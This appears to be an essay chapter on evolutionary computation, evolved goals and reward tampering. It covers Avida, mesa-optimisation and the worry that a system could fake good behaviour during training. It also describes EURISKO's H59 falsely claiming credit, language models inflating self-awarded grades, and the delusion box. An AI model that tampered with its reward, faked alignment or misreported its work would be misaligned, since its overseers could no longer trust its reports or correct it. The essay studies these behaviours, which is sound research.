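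*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) attributes similar failures to behaviour measures that allow too many possibilities or include features unrelated to the task. This is compatible with the success of the 400-number measure, whose numbers were all positions in the maze. The paper's remedy is to score fitness as well as novelty. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* instead combines novelty search with human choices and a conventional objective.

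Even so, a behaviour measure guides evolution less than a fitness function does. Lehman and Stanley had to know that position mattered, but not which positions a successful robot's ancestors would reach. Novelty search is therefore most useful when someone can describe the relevant differences between candidates but does not know which of them lead to a solution.

### Paying for useful work in Avida

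Avida combines self-copying programs with rewards set by a designer. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it in 1993 as a world similar to Tierra. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) explains, researchers can define computing tasks and decide what a program gains by performing them, usually extra processor time.

An organism's offspring takes a nearby place on a grid and destroys any program already there, so organisms that copy themselves faster become more common. According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (2011), organisms speed up their copying mainly by earning extra computing time.

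By the test in the previous section, Avida's task reward is a written score, but it is only part of an organism's fitness. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, express the whole as a product:

fitness = replication efficiency × total reward for tasks.

An organism that performs every task but copies itself badly can therefore lose to one that does less and copies well.

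Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function can evolve. The function, called EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The organisms have only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, more than any other logic function of one or two inputs.

The researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. If a function needed at least n NAND operations, performing it multiplied an organism's supply of processor time by 2ⁿ. The simplest functions therefore doubled the supply, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each organism could earn each reward only once. The researchers then removed some of the rewards to see whether EQU would still evolve.

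| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No single simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of them was rewarded. Those populations tested about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. A reward for EQU alone is a correct score, but it gives no credit until the entire function works. It therefore gives evolution no direction, whereas the score in the maze led it in the wrong one.

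Even with rewards for simpler functions, fitness sometimes fell on the way to EQU. In one population, a mutation destroyed an organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation in the same lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 programs that first performed EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

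Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, because it holds that complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good reply for biology, but the objection still matters for an engineer. The researchers knew which simpler functions might help and how difficult each was, and someone with a less well-understood goal may not know these things.

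### Solving polynomials in a program soup

Cicala and colleagues gave evolution a list of tasks but no order for solving them. Like the 2024 soup, their system starts with random bytes and has no hand-written replicator. It contains 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, in the machine language of the Z80, a simple processor with no multiplication instruction.

The population is divided into 32 *niches*, separate grids that each have their own polynomial to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear, such as 2n, ten are quadratic and four are cubic. In each epoch, the system does the following:

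1. It gives every program a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random.
2. It pairs programs. A program's partner is usually a neighbour, but with a probability of 5 per cent it comes from anywhere in the population.
3. It tests one program in each pair on three random inputs. If all three answers are correct, the chance that the pair interacts rises from 0.3 to 1, minus a small charge for running time.
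4. If the pair interacts, it runs the joined programs as in the 2024 soup, for up to 512 instructions.

A program that answers correctly therefore gets a chance to interact, but the system never copies it. In Avida, extra processor time speeds up an organism that can already reproduce. Here, a program that solves its polynomial but cannot copy itself will eventually be replaced by copies of one that can.

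Programs evolved both to copy themselves and to solve polynomials, although at first copying interfered with solving. The earliest successful replicators copied two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do arithmetic, and the number of solved polynomials fell. Later replicators used a block-copy instruction, which needs only a few bytes, and the number rose again.

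The compact replicators also took over when Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, because they withstand mutation better, but more slowly. They then disabled the block-copy instruction and its closest relatives, leaving one that copies a single byte at a time. Rewarding arithmetic changed how the programs reproduced, although none of the rewards was for reproduction. With tasks, programs built a copying loop around the single-byte instruction, and the loop consistently took over, while without tasks the loop had still not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

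**Exchange between niches** made the harder tasks solvable. Isolated niches solved only linear polynomials. When 5 per cent of pairings were drawn from the whole population, the system also solved quadratic and cubic ones. At 50 per cent, it did worse on the harder tasks than at 5 per cent.

Isolated niches might have failed because they were too small, or because a pass-or-fail test gave them too little information. Cicala and colleagues tested both explanations. They gave each polynomial a separate population of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of a niche, but these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Replacing the pass-or-fail test with a graded score, which gave more credit for numerically closer answers, made no significant difference, probably because a program with closer answers isn't necessarily closer to being correct. Computing n³ on this processor takes nested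 or chained loops, and a program without them may come close on a few inputs for unrelated reasons.

Exchange helped because a program that solved an easier polynomial could move into a niche with a harder one and evolve further there. The researchers recorded the niches that successful lineages had passed through, then used a common path to build a curriculum, in which the whole population worked on one polynomial at a time:

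2n → n² + n → 2n² + n → n³ + n² + n → n³ + n² + n + 3.

This worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than the more obvious sequence the researchers had worked out by hand, which began with n, n² and n³. The path is a rough guide to what evolution reused, because the records show only the last solved niche that supplied material to a lineage, not where each piece of code originated.

Evolved copying was a disadvantage for solving tasks. In a control version, the system overwrote one program with an exact copy of the other. Cicala and colleagues ran each version 2,000 times and counted how often it solved each polynomial.

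| Polynomials | Evolved copying | Hard-wired copying |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Large majority of runs | Large majority of runs |
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

Someone who only wants the polynomials solved would do better to hard-wire the copying, because a program can then use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and its offspring contain no copying errors. Evolved copying is interesting for the study of evolution because it produced more varied routes to each solution, since lineages arrived from a wider range of niches.

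Cicala and colleagues also ran a larger version with 64 niches and polynomials up to the sixth degree. One resulting program, 32 bytes long, both copies itself and computes n⁶ + n² + n. It uses the equivalent form n · (1 + n · (1 + n⁴)), which lets it keep a single running total instead of calculating each power separately. This technique, called Horner's method, evolved without anyone supplying it, although people did choose the polynomial.

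### Open-endedness relative to an observer

Novelty search, Avida and the polynomial soup all depend on a person's choice of measure or task. Without such a choice, it is harder to tell whether a system is producing anything worthwhile or merely changing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining open-endedness relative to an observer.

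In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as programs, designs or strategies, and an observer learns to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty.** For an observer who stops learning at any time t, there is always a harder artifact to come. For every T after t, some later T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
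- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television that shows random noise is not open-ended because it lacks novelty. Once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, nothing on the screen is harder to predict than anything else. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each change may be a surprise, but the sequence lacks learnability because the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

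Whether a system is open-ended can also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Its successive strategies surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them, so the system was open-ended for those players. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it.

The definition does not include usefulness. The observer's measure of error determines which features count, but a person can learn to predict something without having any use for it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics or all proteins might get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins.

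The definition requires an observer to judge whether a system is open-ended, but the observer doesn't have to influence which artifacts survive. The observer can even be part of the system, as when AlphaGo learns from its own play.

### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines what happens when a designer does want control. It distinguishes the designer's *ideal objective*, roughly the intended task, from the *explicit incentives* that drive the search. In ordinary genetic programming, the incentives translate the objective fairly directly, but in an open-ended search they are more like a guess about which conditions might eventually lead to something good. The paper compares the designer to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

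They illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary societies that both want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they share. The free society is more likely to find unexpected stepping stones, but it may also discover and publish new ways to make weapons. The controlled society avoids some of these dangers but may make little progress.

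The evidence on whether people can steer undirected evolution is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so later selection can quickly reshape the products of undirected evolution. Interventions in whole ecosystems have gone worse. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads introduced to Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. The fox breeders could inspect each animal before letting it reproduce, but nobody has that control once a species spreads in the wild.

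### Whether usefulness requires a human criterion

Evolution may produce useful results only when people reintroduce a criterion of their own. Novelty search, Avida and the polynomial soup are all consistent with this.

Biological evolution is the strongest counterexample. As Ecoffet and colleagues point out, it produced human intelligence even though its only explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, which does not seem to involve intelligence. Nobody chose a task or a behaviour measure, and nobody wrote the rules of the world, so the objection to Tierra does not apply here.

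People judged intelligence useful only after it existed, so the claim that a human standard must guide selection to produce something useful is false. A defender of the claim could reply that people still had to judge intelligence useful, but that changes the claim from one about how useful things arise to one about what the word "useful" means. It is close to a tautology that people apply a standard when they call something useful.

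The counterexample is less encouraging as a guide for designers because it is a single history that took billions of years, and only one of its many branches led to human intelligence. The people who consider it a success are also its products, so their existence doesn't show that the outcome was likely. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution would probably not produce human-level intelligence if it ran again. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no straightforward conclusion from the evidence so far.

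When selection doesn't use a human criterion, people also have to find the useful results afterwards. This was easy in the maze, where software could recognize a solution by measuring the robot's distance from the goal. It would be much more expensive for a system that produced millions of unfamiliar proteins, each of which might need a laboratory test.

Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they pursue other goals too, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life depends on this. A designer who hoped to repeat evolution's success might therefore get agents whose goals match neither the designer's intentions nor the rule used to select them.

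## Goals that evolve inside an agent

A person can set the selection rule but let agents' goals evolve. Agents then inherit their goals, which mutate like any other trait. Experiments since the early 1990s show that useful goals can evolve this way, and that the goal that serves an agent best may be quite unlike the selection rule.

### Inherited judgements

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) describe agents that live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain how the agents work. Each has two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* takes in the agent's situation and returns one number for how good it is. The *action network* takes in the same situation and returns a move. The agent's genome contains the weights of both networks, but the evaluation network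 stays fixed for life, while the action network changes with experience:

1. The evaluation network rates the current situation.
2. The agent compares this rating with the one from the previous step.
3. If the rating rose, learning makes the last move more likely in similar situations. If it fell, learning makes the move less likely.
4. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

If an agent steps towards a plant and its rating rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it will become more likely to approach plants. An agent that inherited the opposite judgement would learn to avoid plants just as efficiently, and would starve.

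Fitness in this world is implicit. Agents with enough energy reproduce, by copying their genome with mutations or by combining it with a neighbour's. They do not pass on what they have learned, so each newborn starts with only its inherited judgements and instincts.

*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) explains why something like the evaluation network has to be innate. Learning needs a standard for telling good results from bad ones. If the agent learned that standard too, it would need another standard to guide that learning, and so on. An agent may refine its goals, but at least one standard must come from outside its own learning.

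### Learning, evolution and both

Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one. Their measure was roughly the average time until a population died out. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations with both lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) therefore rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps. It also tested a second design that replaced the neural networks with short ordered lists of soft if-then rules. The table gives the average number of steps a population survived.

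| Population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed weights, no learning or evolution | 905 | |
| Random moves | 864 | |

The neural agents ranked in the same order as in the original result, but the numbers make that result less impressive. Agents with learning alone inherit nothing, so selection has shaped neither their judgements nor their instincts. Adding evolution increased their survival by only 61 steps, or 6 per cent. Replacing the networks with rule lists added 202 steps, and rule-list agents that only learned outlived neural agents that had both learning and evolution. Neural agents with evolution alone did worse than agents that moved at random, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

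The 2,000-step limit probably puts evolution at a disadvantage. Some of the most interesting effects in the original study appeared in runs of more than three million steps, and 479 of the 4,000 populations with both mechanisms were still alive when the new runs stopped. The new results are good evidence that learning helps quickly, but they only weakly support conclusions about what evolved goals contribute over a long period.

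Ackley and Littman also made it fairly easy for a goal to evolve. As Batali and Grundy point out, the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determined which agents died and which reproduced. A network that rated high energy as good was therefore already close to right.

Batali and Grundy removed this help. One of their worlds has 16 states, each written as four binary digits, and an agent's action flips one digit. States with exactly two 1s add to the agent's fitness, states with three or four reduce it, and the rest have no effect. The input doesn't mark which features matter. In some but not all of these simulations, the agents still evolved judgements accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour.

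### The best reward for a limited agent

Evolution often favours agents whose goal is something other than fitness itself. Singh and colleagues developed a framework in 2009 that explains why, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended it in a longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is learning from a numerical reward, and the framework addresses which reward an agent should learn from if someone else will judge the results.

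Let A be the agent, including its learning method, and R the set of rewards it could have. Let P be the range of environments it might be born into, and F the fitness function. The best reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R, where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩.

A newborn agent spends its life in a randomly drawn environment e, learning from a candidate reward r. Its history h records everything it observed and did, and F scores that history. The search repeats this over many environments for each candidate, averages the scores, and chooses the reward with the highest average. The agent tries only to collect r and never sees F.

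The set R includes a reward that translates fitness directly, such as one point for each meal if fitness is the number of meals. By definition, r* does at least as well as this reward, and it can do better if the agent lacks knowledge or time.

**Limited knowledge.** Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors open only on the left. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of another. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent learns a model of the grid and plans with it. The model treats the agent's current observations as containing everything relevant, but the agent cannot see a worm until it reaches it.

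The researchers considered rewards of the form

r = a · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards novelty. It is 0 for an action the agent took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. A search over the weights a and b gave the following results, averaged over 200 environments.

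| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating typically found one worm and then got stuck. Its model predicted food where it had already eaten, so it had no reason to search the other corridors. An agent that moved at random did far better. With the best reward, the agent explored systematically and found a worm about every 25 steps. That reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, although novelty does not directly contribute to fitness.

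**Limited time.** In another experiment, food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to eat on the step right after opening one. The boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 in most other states. Agents therefore learned to run between the boxes and open them while they were still empty, which an observer might call play. When food appeared, these agents could collect it at once, whereas agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

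These advantages depend on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues note that, with enough time, a suitable learning method and a stable environment, a reward based only on fitness would also lead to the best behaviour. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature with a full understanding of the world would do best by trying to maximize its expected number of descendants. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* lists the limits that this line of research tested, including short planning depth, hidden information and mistaken models, and good rewards helped with each of them.

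The researchers tried 54,000 candidate rewards for the boxes one after another, a much more thorough search than a small population could make, so the experiments do not show that evolution would find these rewards. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) is closer to an evolutionary test because it used genetic programming to breed reward functions. The resulting rewards helped agents learn better than the obvious reward for the task did.

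### Rewards that change from parent to child

The formula for r* assumes that the range of environments stays the same, but it changes when agents evolve together, because each agent is part of the others' environment. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that evolution slowly aligns an agent's reward with fitness, while changes in the other agents keep altering what fitness requires. The best reward therefore keeps changing too.

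One response is to let rewards change continuously. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes a simulated world 20 metres square in which plants grow from light and mobile creatures called Ents eat the plants, processed food and each other. Ents can also give one another coins, food and other things, and every action uses energy. They are not scored on survival, and they reproduce by touching when at least one of them is ready to bear offspring.

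An Ent's reward has several components, each weighted by a coefficient. The Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component should bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions that its own experience has modified. Ackley and Littman's agents, by contrast, passed on only mutated or recombined copies of the judgements they were born with.

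Bailey tested the population of Ents by offering it harmful and helpful options. The Ents gave up a behaviour that their original reward encouraged but that proved harmful, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items in their world. Their rewards changed without anyone intervening. Bailey argues that fixed rewards let an agent look for new ways to get the same things when conditions change, but never let it stop valuing those things.

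Bailey still fixed the physics, the energy costs, the available actions and the first Ents' rewards. The most important fixed part is the procedure that turns a parent's experience into new coefficients. This procedure shapes the Ents' goals alongside selection, so the designer still decides how experience changes what the Ents value, though no longer what they value in the long run. Bailey does not expect the process to reach the best possible rewards, since real animals often remain stuck with merely adequate solutions.

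Abrantes and colleagues instead gave up evolved rewards and wrote a fixed reward for the survival and copying of an agent's genes, including copies carried by its relatives. In two simple worlds, agents that learned from this reward were better at surviving and reproducing than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This does not contradict the worm experiment, because they did not compare their agents with ones that had better-chosen rewards of their own. The method also needs outside information about which agents share which genes. Abrantes and colleagues say that the reward is "given by God" and is possible only in a simulation.

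### Programs that make their own children

The procedure for making offspring can also evolve. In ordinary genetic programming, the software applies the same crossover and mutation to every program. Spector's slides *Automatic Programming of Agents by Genetic Programming*, from around 2001, describe *autoconstructive evolution*, in which "Individuals make their own children".

Spector's programming language, Push, makes this possible because its programs can handle pieces of code the same way they handle numbers. A program can therefore contain instructions for building another program, for example by copying its own code but replacing one branch. The child inherits these instructions, possibly altered, and uses them to build its own children. A program that does its task well but makes mostly broken children will have few successful descendants, so selection acts on how programs reproduce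 as well as on how well they do the task.

Tierra's programs also carry their own copying routine, but the system supplies the random mutations. An autoconstructive program can influence which parts of its code change and how, which gives it control over variation but not over selection. A person can still write a score that determines which programs reproduce.

Selection might favour programs that make exact copies of themselves, much as it favoured the digital organisms that turned off their own mutations. A designer could forbid exact copies, but that would take back some of the freedom the programs had been given.

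### When an evolved goal misfires

In all these systems, selection acts on a goal only through the behaviour it produces, so the goal only needs to correlate with fitness in the conditions where it evolved. Batali and Grundy found that even successful agents judged their world in systematically distorted ways. These distortions were often useful because they exploited regularities in that world or made important features easier to learn. A distortion that depends on a regularity stops being useful when the regularity disappears.

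The worm hunter shows how large the loss could be. Suppose its world changes so that a new worm appears immediately wherever the agent eats, allowing it to eat at every step. An action the agent has just taken earns nothing for novelty, so staying there to eat earns 0.147 per step. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 steps and repeats no action until the next lap, so each step earns 0.989 × 15/16, or about 0.93. The reward strongly favours touring, so the agent would eat only in passing. Better planning would not help, because the agent would already be doing what its reward favours.

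A goal can also take up too much of an agent's effort, even in the environment it was selected for. In one of their 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues measured fitness only by eating, but agents could not eat while thirsty. The best rewards included a small penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With some rewards, agents put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they did not eat often enough. The researchers' search rejected those rewards, and selection could do the same in a population that keeps evolving, but it can no longer correct an agent that a designer has taken out of the population and put to work.

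An evolved goal may drift even while selection continues. Ackley and Littman found that, early in a run, the genes for judging food to be good varied little across the population, while those for initial actions towards food varied more. Later this reversed. In the explanation Mitchell and Forrest describe, agents at first had to learn to approach food, so they needed the right judgement. Once approaching food had become an instinct, a faulty judgement did them less harm, and the genes for it could drift.

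Ackley and Littman called a related effect *shielding*. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo explain it, good inborn actions protect a badly adapted learning network from selection. An agent can therefore behave well for generations while its goal gets worse, and the fault may show only when the instinct no longer works and the agent has to learn again. Learning can also provide the protection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that it preserved a viable population but hid poorly adapted agents within it.

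### The argument about mesa-optimisation

Designers gave the agents described so far a place for a goal, such as an evaluation network or a reward. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that selection might produce a goal where nobody had provided a place for one. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A *mesa-optimiser* is an optimiser that another optimisation process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, has produced. Their argument has roughly four premises:

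1. Selection acts on what a system does during training, and not directly on its goal.
2. On varied and difficult tasks, selection may favour systems that search for good actions using an objective of their own, because one general search procedure can replace a great many separate habits.
3. Different objectives can produce equally good behaviour in training, so selection may settle on one that the designer did not intend.
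4. In new conditions, objectives that used to agree can call for different actions.

A selected system may therefore competently pursue an unintended objective. In the example of the red doors, an agent that seeks red things still navigates skilfully when the doors turn blue, but it goes to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a worse case, in which a system understands that it is being trained and behaves well to protect its objective from modification. Good behaviour in training would then be almost no evidence of what the system would do afterwards.

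The main objection is to premise 2. A system can behave well by following a large collection of rules of thumb, without searching for anything. Such a system would also make mistakes in new conditions, but it would not necessarily pursue a wrong goal skilfully. The experiments with evolved rewards cannot answer this objection. The worm hunter does search among plans using an internal reward, but only because its designers built both the planner and the reward. This example supports premises 3 and 4 for agents that already have goals, but it does not show how often selection creates an optimiser unaided.

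Premise 3 is also weaker than it may look. Whether selection is likely to find an unintended objective depends on which objectives are easy to reach, not just on how many fit the training conditions. In the maze, selection might favor redness because a simple network can detect it more easily than the shape of a door, but in another task the intended objective might be the simpler one.

The objection to premise 2 is weaker when engineers build the internal objective themselves. Many reinforcement learning systems have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which learns to predict how much reward will follow. *Reward Function Design* explains that when such a system makes complex plans, it generally evaluates them with the learned critic, not the true reward. Training makes the critic approximate the reward, but the two diverge in situations unlike those in training. The system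 therefore acts on a goal that only resembles the one it was given, even if a person wrote the reward and no search procedure arose through selection.

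## Agents that can rewrite their own scoring rule

The agents described so far could not control how they were selected. Either a person wrote their score, or they competed for memory and processor time. An agent that can change the rule that scores it sets its own objective in the most literal sense. A small model shows how selection acts on programs with this ability.

### A population that marks its own work

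Suppose every program in a population has a behaviour and a scoring rule, both of which can mutate. In each generation, a program runs, applies its own rule to what it did, and leaves copies in proportion to the score. At first the rules are fair and the scores average 0.5. Then a mutation produces a program whose rule always returns 1, the highest possible score.

This mutant leaves twice as many copies as the average rival, so the ratio of mutants to rivals doubles every generation. If mutants start as 0.1 per cent of the population, the ratio starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 2ⁿ to 999 after n generations.

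| Generation | Odds | Mutants' share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

This calculation does not include the mutant's behaviour. Someone who looked only at the scores would see the average rise from 0.5 to almost 1, even if the programs had stopped doing the task. A program that did the task perfectly would also earn a 1 from a fair rule, but a rule that returns a constant is usually much easier to evolve than a perfect solution.

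The result does not occur if the number of copies each program leaves depends on an outside test that the programs cannot change. A mutant that does the task as well as its rivals then leaves as many copies as they do, whatever score it gives itself, while a mutant that does nothing scores zero on the test and leaves no copies.

Combining the self-awarded score with an outside test is not safe. Suppose the self-awarded score counts for 10 per cent and the outside test for 90, and the average rival gets 0.5 on both. A mutant that awards itself a 1 but does no work now gets 0.1 and dies out. A mutant that awards itself a 1 and does average work gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It gains 10 per cent on its rivals each generation and makes up half the population after about 73 generations. The outside test keeps the programs working, but their self-awarded scores still become worthless.

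### The heuristic that took credit

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that ran into this problem in the early 1980s. The program searched for new ideas in fields such as circuit design and war games by applying *heuristics*, rules of thumb such as "if an operator has often succeeded, try to generalize it". The heuristics were stored in the same form as every other concept, so they could also modify one another and create new ones.

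Each concept had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. Energy guns, a weapon in one of the war games, began at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Each concept also had an entry for its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but the journalist George Johnson describes how more and more of these entries named heuristics as the program ran.

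One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group could not see why until they monitored it closely and found that whenever another part of the system produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat finally put a small part of the code, which he called a "meta-level", where the rest of the system could not modify it. This is the same remedy as in the model.

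Under another heuristic, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck EURISKO deleted it among the first. Otherwise, the system could have deleted useful heuristics before reaching it.

EURISKO also did well when it had no access to the scoring, designing fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. A heuristic could add its name to a list of discoverers, but that did not help a fleet win battles against other people's ships.

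### Wireheading

H59 is an early example of wireheading, which means tampering with the reward signal or scoring rule. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which researchers implanted electrodes in rats' brains, and the rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing, but a false entry doesn't help if its goal is to win games.

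*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that wireheading is the best policy when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and three conditions hold. The conditions are that a tampering action always yields an expected reward of 1, that every honest action has an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1, and that the agent can tamper at every step. Tampering then beats any honest action by at least 1 − r. For example, suppose an honest action earns 0.8 and the agent discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step. Constant tampering is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while one honest step followed by constant tampering is worth 0.8 + 9 = 9.8.

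The proof is short because its conditions ensure that tampering always works and that no one will notice and stop it. Otherwise, the agent would have to weigh the risk of failure against the gain.

Africa and Ting also tested whether models learn this policy in practice. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news stories. In one version, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. A third version had no self-grading.

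When the grades Llama gave its own summaries counted as reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside evaluator set the reward instead, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-grading did not always lead a model to neglect the task. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

Removing the reward for high grades reduced grade inflation but did not make the grades accurate. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The remaining 0.55 was overconfidence that the reward did not cause. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, this overconfidence was close to zero or negative. The experiment was small, and the model could cheat just by writing a high number, so it provides little evidence about harder forms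 of tampering.

### The delusion box

An agent that cannot change its scoring rule may still be able to falsify the information the rule uses. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine this possibility with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents with unlimited computing power would use the box.

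- **A reward-seeking agent** receives its reward as part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- **A goal-seeking agent** tries to reach a goal defined by its observations. It has the box display the observations that count as success whenever this is quicker than achieving the goal.
- **A prediction-seeking agent** tries to predict its next observation. It makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
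- **A knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many theories of its world as possible. Observations that it has written itself tell it nothing new about the world, so it has no lasting use for the box.

The reward-seeking agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it expects at least P. If it does not, it expects at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that a world without a box would give it the maximum reward. The first quantity is larger when

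P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and some are less rigorous than theorems. They also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It already gets the maximum reward from the box, so all it can lose is the program that keeps the box running.

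*Model-based utility functions*, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, are one answer to the delusion box. A *utility function* gives each possible course of events a number, and the agent prefers those with higher numbers. Hibbard's agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, then applies the utility function to the model instead of to the observations. If its utility function values chess victories, the agent can predict that the box would show it victories without producing any, so it has no reason to use the box.

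One objection is that the agent's model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply about accidents, but the designer still has the difficult job of specifying what the agent should value within a model it has learned for itself.

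### Judging a change by the old goal or the new one

An agent may also be able to change its own utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types this command depends on how it evaluates the future.

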